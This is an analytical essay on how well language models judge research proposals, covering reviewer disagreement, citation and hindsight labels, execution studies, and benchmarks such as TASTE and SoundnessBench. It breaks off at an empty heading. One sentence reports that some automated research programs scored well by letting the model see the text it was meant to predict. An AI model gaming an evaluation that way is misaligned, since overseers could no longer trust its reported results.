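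Even a small drift in ratings can look like progress. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model judge to the first round's ratings and had it choose the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, which many studies would report as an improvement. But the control's score rose by more, although nobody had improved it. After subtracting each researcher's change on the control, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. That interval includes sizable gains, so the tuning may still have helped.

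### Two committees, one paper

Finished papers come with labels that other people have already produced, such as acceptance decisions. Xin and colleagues took conference submissions, had a language model reduce each paper to its question, motivation, method and experiment plan, and paired accepted papers with rejected ones from the same area. In a check on 200 sets, people who judged only the ideas agreed with the papers' outcomes 84.5% of the time. The benchmark leaves out pairs whose average review scores differ by less than half a point, which removes the most doubtful labels but also the hardest choices.

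The labels still depend on who happened to review the paper. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has measured this effect twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, with only 22 in common.

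*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger repeat in 2021, in which the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its reviews again. These figures slightly understate the disagreement because they include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) excludes those papers and puts the disagreement at 26.6%.

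The committees were least reliable at the top. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, and they had three in common. Picking at random would have given them about one. A paper that one committee rejected, by contrast, had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. So a rejection is a fairly dependable label, but "among the very best", the label the ministry would most like to have, is close to a lottery. (The choice of highlights also took into account whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which may have made it more subjective.)

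The two committees also mostly raised different points. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared their reviews of accepted papers from the 2021 experiment. Only about 35% of the points one committee raised had even a loose counterpart in the other's reviews.

Other fields show similar disagreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, including some in physics, medicine and the social sciences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, an independent reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time.

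### Citations

Seven years after the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether papers with higher review scores had collected more citations. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted papers, and 0.22 among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. One of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The correlation was probably lower for accepted papers partly because their scores were all fairly high and so varied little, but a filter also has to make its final choice among ideas that look good.

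Citations and reviews measure different things, so a judge can predict one well and the other badly. In tests by Xin and colleagues, a judge trained on citations compared ideas from pairs of papers. It picked the idea from the more-cited paper 60.6% of the time, but the idea from the better-reviewed paper only 51.6% of the time.

Citations may not be a better measure of an idea. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure models' research taste, ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations. The paper suggests that this ranking may partly reflect how much computing power a team had or how famous its members were. It also notes that all the ranked papers describe experiments that succeeded, so the test cannot show whether a judge recognises an idea that won't work. The problem is worse for rice, because farmers can adopt a method without citing anyone.

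### Did somebody publish the idea later?

Citations can only be used to score ideas that already have a paper. To score a generated idea, one can restrict the generator to older literature and check whether researchers later published something similar. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) did this with 200 ideas on ten AI topics, comparing them with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. Half the ideas came from a system that read earlier papers first, and half from the same language model given only a topic name.

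A program looked for papers close in meaning to each idea. Each match got a score from 0 to 1 based on its citations (60%) and whether it appeared at a leading conference (40%). The idea got the score of its best match, or zero if it had none.

Ideas from the system that read papers scored an average of 0.297 on later publication, two and a half times the 0.119 of the others. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the reading system, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on later publication (a correlation of −0.29), while those it rated as more feasible scored somewhat higher (0.25). The judge tended to rate grand, vague proposals highly. For example, it gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent systems, which matched no later publication.

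This is a reason to distrust the judge's novelty ratings, but the label is also biased toward ideas that resemble what researchers did anyway. An idea with no precedent may match nothing for decades, so even a perfect judge's novelty ratings should correlate somewhat negatively with the label. The results are also sensitive to the similarity threshold. Nearly all texts about AI had similarities between 0.91 and 0.98, and Jiang counted 0.96 or higher as a match. With a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea matched something and the difference between the systems nearly vanished.

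Using a language model to decide what counts as a match can also favor broad forecasts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had a model compare forecasts with later machine-learning papers, and separately had a model rate how broad each forecast was. The narrowest forecasts matched 20.5% of the time and the broadest 40.6%. Human judgments aren't a firm standard either. In an earlier round of the project, eight annotators barely agreed on which papers matched which ideas (agreement score 0.135, where 0 is chance).

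### When the judge already knows the answer

A test based on later papers works only if the model wasn't trained on them. Jiang split the literature at June 2023 but used a generator whose training text ran to December 2023, so the generator may have been trained on half a year of the papers it was supposed to predict. Jiang describes those six months as a safety margin, but they make the test less reliable. One of the paper's highlighted successes is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators, which came out in August 2023. Both systems used the same model, so this leak alone doesn't explain the gap between their results, but some of the apparent predictions may have been reproduced from the training text.

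Judges have the same problem, which *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls temporal knowledge leakage. The model recalls an outcome that it should be predicting. A judge that has read about successful drainage trials will correctly favour the drainage proposal, but the ministry can't tell from this whether the judge could have predicted the trials' results.

One way to detect leakage is to remove everything from a question except the date. If a model still gives the right outcome, it must be recalling it from its training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used this and other probes and found that modern models recall outcomes they were supposed to forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of leakage in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

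The safest tests use unpublished ideas whose results only the experimenters know, or results that appeared after the model's training ended. *Proof of Time* (2026) uses the second method. For most models, it freezes the available evidence at January 2025 and takes its labels from what happened later. GPT-5.2 had training text up to the end of August 2025, so it needed a separate start date of 1 September. Such a test goes out of date with every new model, and Xin and colleagues plan to renew theirs twice a year.

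Even if a result is recent, the judge may find it by searching the web, or the description of the idea may give it away. *TastyBench* had a model summarise papers for the judge, with strict instructions to leave out every result and to present any advantage of the method as a hypothesis.

Leakage inflates a judge's score most in fields with a large literature. A judge may therefore score well on machine learning partly from memory, and do much worse in a field with little published work to remember.

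### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The most direct check is the result of trying the idea. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 study. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI one. Participants chose their preferred topics but were assigned ideas at random, without being told the source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, reviewed the papers and the code.

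The table shows average scores from 1 to 10 for the same ideas before and after the experiments.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' fall in effectiveness was thus part of a general decline, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones. They scored significantly lower on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if every review is counted separately, but not if each idea is counted once.

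The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. The later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that hardly any of the first reviewers had mentioned.

Some AI ideas called for more than anyone could deliver in three months. One reviewer was excited by a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The participant replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Participants replaced the planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

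A judge that had learned to reproduce the first scores perfectly would have rated the AI ideas 0.8 points above the human ones overall, but they ended up 0.6 points below. Overrating all AI proposals equally does no harm if the ministry only ranks them against each other, but the first scores also failed to rank the AI ideas correctly. The correlation between their first and final overall scores was −0.09, and for excitement it was −0.32. For the human ideas, the overall correlation was 0.16. If the true correlation is near zero, the ministry would gain almost nothing by filtering.

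With only 24 AI ideas, however, the true correlation for overall scores could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.3, and noise in both sets of reviews pulls the measured correlation towards zero. All the ideas were also about prompting language models, and such ideas may be unusually hard to judge in advance. The study therefore does not settle whether first impressions contain some useful information. It gives much stronger evidence that they favour AI ideas too much, which matters when the ministry has to decide whether even its top proposal deserves a trial.

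The labels cost about $2,900 per idea, not counting computing, because Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus $600 and reviewers $50 per review. The labels also still depend partly on opinion, since the final scores are reviewers' judgments of one person's attempt to carry out the idea.

In parts of computing, machines can now test ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written ideas into code, runs the code, and measures the result. It handles two tasks, training a small language model faster and making another better at mathematics. On the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run, so a failure may be due more to the model writing the code than to the idea. During development, some programs also got good scores by letting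 the model see the text it was supposed to predict. The approach also needs an existing program to modify and a number to improve, so it would not work for an idea that has to be tested in a rice field.

### What agreement with experts can show

Because results are so hard to get, most studies still compare judges' verdicts with expert opinion. When the experts disagree, a perfect score is impossible, and it isn't obvious what a good score would be.

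Suppose each reviewer's score is the sum of a part that all reviewers share and a personal part that is independent of everyone else's, and both parts follow bell curves. If two reviewers agree on 61% of pairs, their scores correlate at about 0.34. A judge whose scores matched the shared part exactly would correlate with a single reviewer at √0.34, or about 0.58, and would agree with that reviewer on about 70% of pairs. So a judge can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no information beyond what they collectively have. Agreement much above 70% would suggest that the judge had learned one reviewer's habits, or that the test contained only easy pairs.

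A low score is ambiguous too, because the judge may be poor or the labels may be noisy. Having more reviewers score each idea helps to separate the two. If the label is the average of four reviewers' scores, the same ideal judge would agree with it on about 81% of pairs, and label noise could no longer explain a score of 55%.

High agreement shows that a judge could replace an expert's first reading, which is useful if the ministry would otherwise pay for one, but it doesn't show that the expert's reading was right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that if a conference must make mistakes, inconsistent ones may be better, because consistent ones always exclude the same kind of paper.

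This applies even more to language models, since one model may judge every proposal in a field. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can be much more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS, especially when the models come from the same family. Those models may agree because they share good judgment or because they share the same mistakes. Si and colleagues warn that replacing reviewers with a model may mean "trading variance for bias", where verdicts are steadier but rest on irrelevant features of the text.

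Averaging more experts' scores cannot remove an error they all share. If Si and colleagues had hired ten times as many reviewers in 2024, they would probably have measured the AI ideas' early lead more precisely, but the lead would still have disappeared when people ran the experiments.

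## How closely do models agree with experts?

Experiments from 2026 had conflicting results. In one, leading models could barely predict which of two proposals experts would prefer. In others, models agreed with experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. Some of the same models appear in both sets of results, so the choice of models alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

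### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

The discouraging result comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested models on research proposals about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The study started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked out questions that might have led to it. In one question, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads does well in tests, but new kinds of attack still get through in real use. The question is what research would help.

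The same model then wrote about 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering and polishing left 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, scoring proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher) and stating how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. Because the pairs did not talk to each other, Baig and colleagues could compare one researcher's scores with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not influenced that researcher.

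The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals written for the same question.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%. Agreement rose only among judgments in which a researcher still had strong confidence after discussion, from 59% to 68%. These made up 65 of 353 comparisons, so the researchers had no dependable preference about most of the proposals. The rise could also be partly luck, given how few comparisons it is based on.

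Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or a literature search might have resolved these disagreements, about a third of the total. Competent people who read a proposal carefully can still disagree for other reasons. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease of execution differently.

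For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They included pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, and limited each proposal to ten pairs because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% of these pairs right. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took one score for each proposal from researchers other than the first researcher and their discussion partner, and checked which was higher. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

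The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest and was the only one to beat guessing by more than the margin of error, which is about ten percentage points either way for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored near 50%, although both were among the best models at practical tasks such as programming.

### What helped the models and what misled them

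Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort the models put into it. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also improved when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%. None of the four other models in this comparison improved on both tasks. A gain of 12 percentage points on 92 pairs is only 11 more correct answers, so the benefit of more effort is uncertain even for Fable 5.

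Giving models the researchers' scoring instructions helped all five, most of all Claude Opus 4.8 (from 40% to 55%) and Fable 5 (from 46% to 60%). Adding examples of the researchers' preferences on other proposals raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% and that of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, from 59% to 66%, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Kimi K3's 66% was the highest score in the experiment, but it is probably partly due to luck, since it is the best of twenty results on a small test. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the models often used the examples to take shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

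Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probability that a given proposal would win by up to 25 percentage points. The reported scores average over both orders, so a model can't gain or lose by favoring whichever proposal comes first. But the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

The scoring instructions told people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Models still based 42% of their explanations on this criterion when both proposals in a pair were written for the same question, compared with 5% when they were written for different questions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

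Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, compared with the 9 expected from guessing. It seems to have consistently applied a criterion that the researchers had set aside, which is easier to fix than an inability to judge proposals.

Readers objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and could not search the web. The disagreements caused by misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work support this objection. Another reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not.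 The benchmark's developers replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. They also argued that a good reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from imitating a discussion.

### Studies in which models keep up with experts

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion in *InsightPro*. They condensed 256,227 AI papers into a database of findings and open problems, had models use it to generate research ideas, and scored the ideas with model judges. To check the judges, they asked three experts to score 72 ideas from 12 areas of AI research without knowing which of six systems had produced each idea. The systems followed different procedures for generating ideas, but all of them used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the ideas.

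The experts scored six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. Averaged over the six, their scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Astra was judging its own ideas, but it had written all 72, so a general preference for its own writing could not favour one over another. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness, where the experts also agreed least. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, and the lowest correlation was 0.43, for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model.

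In *IdeaScientist*, a separate team (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had two experts score 50 proposals from nine systems. The two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best of the five model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The judges agreed more with one another than with the experts. Each judge's correlation with the average of the other four was between 0.67 and 0.78. Part of that difference is expected, because an average of four judges contains less noise than an average of two experts. The rest may come from good judgment that the models share, or from shared habits.

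The largest collection of expert opinions comes from *Ideation Arena*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They gave 24 systems the titles and abstracts of a published computer-science paper's references, and asked each for a new research proposal. Then 105 researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons between proposals from two systems, without knowing which systems had written them. Fourteen models judged the same pairs. The table shows how often some of these models agreed with the experts, counting ties as half.

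| Judge | Overall quality | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4 | 65.8% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3% | 61.8% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.3% | 62.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Guessing | 50.6% | 51.3% | 51.7% |

Most judges scored in the low to middle 60s on overall quality and did worst on feasibility. Generating proposals and judging them are different skills. Experts rated GPT-5.1's proposals the best of all 24 systems, but it was only average as a judge.

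The experts agreed with one another on overall quality 56.8% of the time, and all 14 model judges agreed with the experts more often than that. Ties probably lowered the experts' percentage, so it is not a fair target for the models, and exceeding it does not mean they judged better than the experts. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Without ties, that would correspond to roughly 80% agreement.

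*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, but its judges compared experiment reports rather than proposals. The researchers generated ideas about language models and ran them through an automated system that carried out small experiments and wrote reports. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. The model judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also sided with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

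Experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, so even a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual experts only 72–78% of the time, depending on how the votes were distributed. A score of 68% is therefore close to the best possible, although with ten pairs the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%. However, the model and the experts were judging finished reports, so they could see what had happened when a machine tried each idea. Artiles and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to compare hundreds of ideas before any experiment, but they had not checked it against experts on that task.

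### The studies side by side

The percentages marked "about" in this table are correlations converted into pairwise accuracy to make the results easier to compare. The conversion formula assumes randomly chosen pairs and scores that follow a bell curve.

| Study | What people and models judged | Experts with one another | Best model with experts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baig and colleagues | 92 clear-cut pairs from one generator | 77% | 60% |
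| Liu and colleagues (*InsightPro*) | 72 ideas from six systems | 0.57, about 69% | 0.59, about 70% |
| Liu and colleagues (*IdeaScientist*) | 50 proposals from nine systems | 0.56, about 69% | 0.59, about 70% |
| Chen and colleagues | Over 6,000 pairs from 24 systems | 56.8%, lowered by ties | 72.6% |
| Artiles and colleagues | 10 pairs of finished reports | 58% | 68% |

The conflict is larger than it looks from the percentages, because TASTE includes only pairs that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart out of five. These pairs should be easier to judge than random ones, yet most models did no better than chance.

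### Small samples, averages and newer models

Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. *IdeaScientist* compares each model with the average of two experts, which is easier to agree with than a single expert, but compares the experts with each other one to one. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third expert of the same kind should correlate with their average at

0.56 / √((1 + 0.56)/2) ≈ 0.63.

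By that standard, the best three judges (0.51 to 0.59) were slightly worse than a human expert. The same correction may apply to *InsightPro*, which reports 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. If that figure is a correlation with the average of the three experts, Astra did worse than the 0.67 that would be expected of a fourth expert. If it is a correlation with one expert at a time, Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Either way, the models did much better than chance.

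The samples are also too small to rank a good model against an expert. With 72 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7, and with 50 proposals the range is wider still. The difference between 0.59 and 0.57 therefore means nothing. But even a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 63% of random pairs. Luck could explain much of the gap between that and Fable 5's 60%, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other 18 models. (They all faced the same 92 pairs, though, so an unlucky selection would have hurt all of them at once.)

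Newer models do not explain the conflict either. Claude Opus 4.8 was near chance on TASTE, yet it was one of the five judges in *IdeaScientist*, all of which were roughly comparable to the experts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge in *Ideation Arena*, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was indistinguishable from guessing on TASTE. GPT-6 Astra came out after the TASTE experiment, and stronger models in *InsightPro* agreed more closely with the experts, but even the weakest judge in that study, whose agreement with the experts was 0.43, would get about 64% of random pairs right.

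The field may matter more, because the value of a safety proposal often depends on how future AI systems will behave, which nobody can look up, while many machine learning ideas can be checked with an established test. That fits with how often the safety researchers disagreed because they had different expectations. But this remains a guess, since no study has tested the same judges in AI safety and in another field under the same rules. Chen and colleagues ran small trials with four experts each in biology and physics. The experts agreed 53.9% of the time in biology and 55.6% in physics, almost as often as in computer science (56.8%). Chen and colleagues did not report how model judges did in biology or physics.

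### A pool of similar ideas is harder to judge

The most likely explanation is the pool of ideas, though this too is an inference. All the proposals in TASTE came from one model under one procedure, which discarded most of what the model wrote and polished the rest, so the obviously bad proposals were gone before any expert saw them. Experts agreed with each other on the remaining proposals only 53% of the time before discussion. Both the experts and the model judge were also close to chance in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, where most of the AI ideas had already passed a selection step.

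Treating each expert's score again as a shared part plus personal noise shows how strong this effect can be. If the shared part, the quality that all experts perceive, has variance *V* and the noise has variance *N*, two experts' scores correlate at

*V* / (*V* + *N*).

A correlation of 0.57, as in *InsightPro*, requires *V* to be somewhat larger than *N*. Agreement on 53% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If the experts were equally noisy but the ideas varied about a quarter as much in quality, the correlation would fall from 0.57 to 0.09. A judge that correlated with experts at 0.59 in the varied pool would correlate at about 0.10 in the uniform one, and agree with an expert on 53% of random pairs, even though it was no worse at judging.

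*Ideation Arena* is at the other extreme, with systems ranging from GPT-5.1 to old models running inside elaborate procedures that made their proposals worse. Chen and colleagues rate the systems on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead normally means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best system has 1,294 points and the worst has 675, so the best should beat the worst in about 97% of comparisons.

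Based on these ratings, a judge that always picked the proposal from the higher-rated system, without comparing the ideas, would agree with the experts about 73% of the time. This assumes that every pair of systems is compared equally often. The best of the 14 judges agreed with the experts 72.6% of the time.

The judges did not know which systems had written the proposals, but the weak systems were easy to spot. Chen and colleagues describe those systems' proposals as short, full of generic terms, and often missing whole parts, such as an analysis of the problem. A judge can therefore get the top score without being able to choose between two good proposals, although this doesn't prove that the judges relied on such signs. The published results don't break down the judges' accuracy by how closely matched the two systems were, which would help settle the question.

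The pools in the other two studies fall in between. The systems in *IdeaScientist* differed widely, with average overall scores from 53 to 75 out of 100 on one underlying model. *InsightPro* had a less mixed pool because it used a single generator and six fairly strong systems. But GPT-6 Astra rated two of the six about half a point or more above the others on importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who recognised the style of those two systems could have predicted some of the scores without evaluating the ideas.

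Judges could still use style as a clue, because Liu and colleagues removed the systems' names but did not rewrite the ideas into a common format. Another of their experiments shows that presentation can affect a model judge's scores. They had a model expand short descriptions of ideas into detailed plans without changing the core ideas. For one of the systems, soundness scores rose from 3.79 to 4.08 and importance scores fell slightly, although only the descriptions had changed. Experts did not score the expanded versions, so it is unclear whether people would react the same way. If they would, some of the agreement between models and experts reflects a shared preference for more thorough text.

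Experts and models both slightly prefer longer proposals, but not enough for length alone to explain their agreement. When two systems in *Ideation Arena* had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal 53–59% of the time, depending on the criterion they were judging, and models preferred it 51–62% of the time.

So even if a model agreed closely with agronomists on the agriculture ministry's first thousand rice proposals, it might not agree with them on the hundred that pass a first round of filtering, which will be more like the proposals in TASTE.

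### The filter that helped people but not models

However, a uniform pool cannot be the whole explanation. To counteract it, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score, and the researchers' agreement rose to 77%. If the models had judged the same quality as the researchers, with about as much noise, their accuracy should have risen too. Most models' accuracy stayed near 50%, so the researchers apparently shared some basis for their preferences that those models missed.

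It is unclear where that basis came from. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and may have shared tastes that other safety researchers lack. If so, the filter would have selected the pairs on which those tastes were strongest, and a model could fail because it shared the views of a different group of experts. Alternatively, the researchers may have recognised proposals that would not work. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels cannot be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

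There is less to explain for Fable 5, whose 69% on pairs written for different questions is within the margin of error of the researchers' 77%. Most of its remaining errors seem to come from its attention to the question. To test whether the pool of proposals explains the models' low agreement with the researchers, one could mix the TASTE proposals with some from a much weaker generator, in the same format, and have the same researchers and models score them all. If agreement rose to the level in *InsightPro*, the pool would be the main cause. If it stayed low, the field or the researchers' particular tastes would be the better explanation.

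## Do models reject weak ideas?

A filter helps only by rejecting ideas. The agriculture ministry can test ten of its 1,000 proposals, so it has to reject 990. A judge that approves everything has perfect recall but is no help. If a filter keeps every good idea, also keeping half the bad ones only doubles the odds that an idea that passes is good, while keeping 1% of them raises those odds a hundredfold.

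A judge can pick the better of two ideas without having to reject weak ones. When language models judge each idea separately, they approve many weak ones, a tendency known as optimism bias.

### A low threshold or poor discrimination

Suppose a judge approves every proposal that scores at least 6 out of 10, and gives bacterium 9, drainage 8 and loudspeaker 7. It approves all three, even though loudspeaker can't work. The threshold is too low, but this is easy to fix because the judge ranked loudspeaker last. The ministry can raise the threshold to 8 or keep only the top two proposals.

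If the judge gives all three proposals a 7, no threshold separates the loudspeaker proposal from the other two, and a quota would have to choose at random. This judge can't tell good ideas from bad ones (it lacks discrimination), and neither a threshold nor a quota can fix that.

A high false-positive rate can occur because the judge's threshold is too low or because it can't tell good ideas from bad ones. Distinguishing these faults also requires the recall, which is the share of good ideas the judge accepts. A low threshold lets through more good ideas as well as more bad ones, while a judge that can't tell them apart accepts the same share of both.

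### Proposals without their results

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals they had rebuilt from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. They started with 35,209 submissions and kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness. They counted papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound. They dropped the papers in between, which left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

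A model then turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments, almost word for word, and leaving out the results. Other models split each proposal into individual claims and checked whether the original paper supported each one. Ho and colleagues discarded a proposal if the paper supported fewer than 70% of its claims.

One of the unsound proposals concerns the activation function, a formula that a neural network applies to the numbers passing through it. The usual function turns negative numbers into zero. The proposal was to drop their minus signs instead, in the hope that the network would keep more information and generate better images. But the only planned test was on MNIST, a small and easy collection of handwritten digits. Reviewers gave the proposal an average soundness score of 1.0.

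The standard prompt asked each model to explain its reasoning step by step and then label the proposal's rigour high or low. The strict prompt told the model to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling. The table shows the share of the proposals that some of the models kept.

| Model | Sound kept, standard prompt | Unsound kept, standard prompt | Sound kept, strict prompt | Unsound kept, strict prompt |
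|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 35.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |

With the standard prompt, nine of the 12 models kept more than 70% of the unsound proposals. On average, the strict prompt cut false approvals sharply but also rejected most of the sound proposals. (These averages are the lenient and strict filters in the earlier example of five good ideas in a thousand.)

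Switching from the standard prompt to the strict one made one of the best models worse at filtering proposals and another better. GPT-5.4 was the most critical judge with the standard prompt, and with the strict one it rejected all 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 approved almost everything with the standard prompt but became a fairly useful filter with the strict one. So a ministry can't assume that a prompt that works well with one model will work with another.

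### What the strict prompt changed

A standard analysis of yes-or-no decisions can separate a judge's threshold from its discrimination. Suppose the judge forms a hidden score for each proposal and approves those above its threshold. The scores of sound proposals follow one bell curve, and those of unsound proposals follow another of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

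*d* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-positive rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves *d* the same.

The strict prompt made Llama-3.3-70B reject far more proposals by raising its threshold, but it didn't improve the model's discrimination. Its *d* is 0.46 with the standard prompt and 0.44 with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 became a better filter with the strict prompt because its threshold improved. Its discrimination, if anything, got slightly worse, with *d* falling from 1.33 to 1.01. GPT-5.4 has a *d* of 1.04 with the standard prompt, so it was no better than Opus 4.6 at telling the proposals apart and only had a higher threshold.

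A judge with a *d* of 1 that gave graded scores would rank a sound proposal above an unsound one about 76% of the time. That is well above guessing, though the test leaves out borderline proposals. At the other extreme, Kimi-Linear-48B, a small open-weight model, kept 84.6% of the sound proposals and 86.2% of the unsound ones, so it showed no ability to tell them apart.

SoundnessBench therefore shows that most of the models have badly placed thresholds, and that the models' ability to tell sound ideas from unsound ones ranges from none to moderate. The ministry can avoid the threshold problem by ranking its proposals and taking the top ten, but it would still need a threshold to decide whether those ten deserve trials. A funder that has to answer each application as it arrives can't rank them first, and neither can an automated research system deciding whether to run its next experiment.

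### Other explanations for the approvals

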